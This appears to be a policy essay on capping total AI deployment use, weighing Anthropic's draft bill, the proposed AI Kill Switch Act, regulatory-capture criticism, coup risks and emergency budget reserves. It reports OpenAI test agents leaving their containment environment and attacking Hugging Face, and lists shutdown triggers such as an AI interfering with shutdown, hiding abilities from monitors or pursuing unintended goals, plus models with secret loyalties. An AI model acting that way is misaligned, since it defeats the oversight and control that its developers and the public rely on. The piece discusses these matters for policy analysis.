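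Anthropic has changed its position on who should decide. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. The company then circulated a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

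In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) explains that a government agency could block even an internal training run through a defined administrative process. Parekh considers this close to a licence to train, because the agency could act even when no risk is imminent.

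Imminent catastrophe would be a poor test for a cap on total use. When fifty purchasing agents respond to a price alert, no single order is a catastrophe, and the burst would be over before a judge could review the case. With a cap, people argue over the limit in advance. Once the budget runs out, whoever wants more has to justify it, whereas under Anthropic's draft a model keeps running until the government proves its case.

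The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would put the order first and the court second. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI identified the Hugging Face attackers as its own agents. The text of U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such a company to cut off users or shut a system down after any of these incidents:

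- the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

Conduct during "red-teaming or other structured testing" doesn't count. OpenAI might have argued that this exempted its July agents because they were working on a test, even though they had left the environment meant to contain them.

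A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A developer that earned more than that from a model might prefer to pay, though the government could also ask a court to intervene.

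Charles (2026) warns in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* that the bill would let the government shut down AI on a whim. That is an exaggeration, because the bill lists the incidents that allow a shutdown, but the same official would declare the incident, issue the order and decide the first appeal. A company that separates duties would not give one clerk that much control over a $40,000 payment.

The bill comes fairly close to a cap in one provision, which says the Secretary must consider requiring developers to be able to reduce a model's inference rate, its users' access or its computing power. A developer that could slow all copies at once would have much of what it needs to enforce a fixed cap. But the bill sets no cap, and emergency orders come only after an incident. A burst of purchases might never qualify as an incident, because agents that respond to a price alert are doing what their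 operators intended.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is even closer to a deployment-wide cap. It bars every copy of a new model from doing research on more capable models for the first 14 days (B is zero and W is those 14 days), after which the limit ends.

Amodei also considered limiting the compute that developers use for research on new capabilities, but now prefers to block models that reach dangerous abilities without matching safeguards. Parekh reports that Amodei prefers this because it rewards developers for making models safer instead of only slowing them down. A fixed cap on total use would not provide that reward, but a cap that rises when a developer demonstrates better safeguards would, provided that someone other than the developer judges the evidence.

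State laws complicate the question of who sets the cap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed. That works well for safety tests, but if California set a lower cap on a model's worldwide use, it would also be setting the cap for customers in Texas. To avoid this, a state would have to count only the use within its borders toward its cap.

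### The charge of regulatory capture

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg*, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means companies bending regulation to serve their own interests. In September, Karpf (2026), who favours regulation, also pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

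Sacks objects more specifically to how Anthropic's draft bill would affect small companies. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, and Sacks said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported him saying that the leading models were trained with about 100 times as many operations.

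A second condition can protect small firms. Anthropic's June framework (2026) would have applied only to companies that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This answers much of the complaint for now, though more companies will cross a fixed threshold as the industry grows. A company could also split into smaller ones to stay below the threshold, which the Kill Switch Act addresses by adding together the revenue of affiliated companies.

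Whether a cap on total use would favour large developers depends on its form. A cap of $480 million on every model would restrict the most popular models first and hardly affect newcomers. An industry-wide total divided according to past sales would restrict newcomers most. Compliance would also take a larger share of a small developer's income. If the ledger, audits and lawyers cost $5 million a year, a developer earning $10 million would spend half its income on them, while one earning $5 billion would spend 0.1%.

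Sacks prefers product liability to government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei wants both. Liability is a weak substitute for a cap because it applies after the damage is done, and a court would struggle to assign fault when each order was permitted and only their combined effect caused harm.

### Could a cap help somebody seize power?

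Past coups needed the cooperation of many people, so soldiers or officials could stop one by refusing. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, warns that leaders may not need those people if AI systems can do their jobs. Leaders could deploy systems that are loyal only to them. Somebody could train secret loyalties into a model, or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself.

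Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, audit them for secret loyalties, guard against tampering by insiders, and disclose what their models can do and how they use computing power. They also want several independent parties to have access to the strongest systems, governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

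The last rule also limits a total, but it applies to one person's authority rather than one model's use. A deployment-wide cap would not replace it, and a cap that covered only customers would make exclusive access worse. Suppose customers run 6 million instances and the developer's leaders control another 1 million, or 14% of the total. If a cap cuts the customers to 3 million and doesn't apply to the leaders, the leaders' share rises to 25%.

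Whoever runs the cap could abuse it. An official who can halt a model could cut off an opposition party's agents the week before an election, and one who grants exceptions could exempt the security services. Registries of who owns which agents would make it easier to choose targets.

A cap is therefore likely to reduce the danger only if it also binds the developer's leaders and the government. Separating duties would also help. One body could set the total and another could grant exceptions, and a halt could lapse after 72 hours unless a court confirmed it. Davidson and colleagues advise against centralising AI development unless other risks make it necessary. By the same reasoning, several caps with different administrators would be safer than one worldwide ledger, even though the count would be less accurate.

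### When the budget runs out

Low limits can also harm people. With the settings in Mohammadi's simulation, a shared budget would have blocked about 99% of the orders from a thousand agents. Some blocked orders could be important, such as a hospital's orders for medicines.

One reply is to reserve part of the budget. Out of $480 million a day, a regulator could set aside $50 million that only agents working for hospitals, power companies and emergency services could use. If those services normally used $20 million, the other $30 million would sit idle on most days so that it was available when they needed more. Every customer would want to count as critical, so the regulator would have to keep the list short and check who was on it.

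Small customers also need protection from large ones. Guaranteeing each of 100,000 customers $1,000 a day would take up $100 million of the daily cap. Only verified customers should get the guarantee, to prevent customers from opening several accounts to claim it more than once.

Reserved shares can still run out, so critical services also need another way to work. The Kill Switch Act directs the Secretary to consider requiring a way to move operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version would not help if the cap covered the whole model family, because its use would count against the same budget. In that case, a hospital would need a different developer's model or staff who could take over.

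An officer on duty could grant exceptions for unforeseen needs from a separate, limited allowance like the one in Mohammadi's design. Each exception would need a named approver, a reason, an amount and an expiry time. An auditor whom the developer doesn't pay should review every exception afterwards. The regulator could publish the number and size of exceptions without naming the customers. If the officer used up the allowance month after month for ordinary work, that would be good evidence that B was too low, and the regulator should raise B openly.
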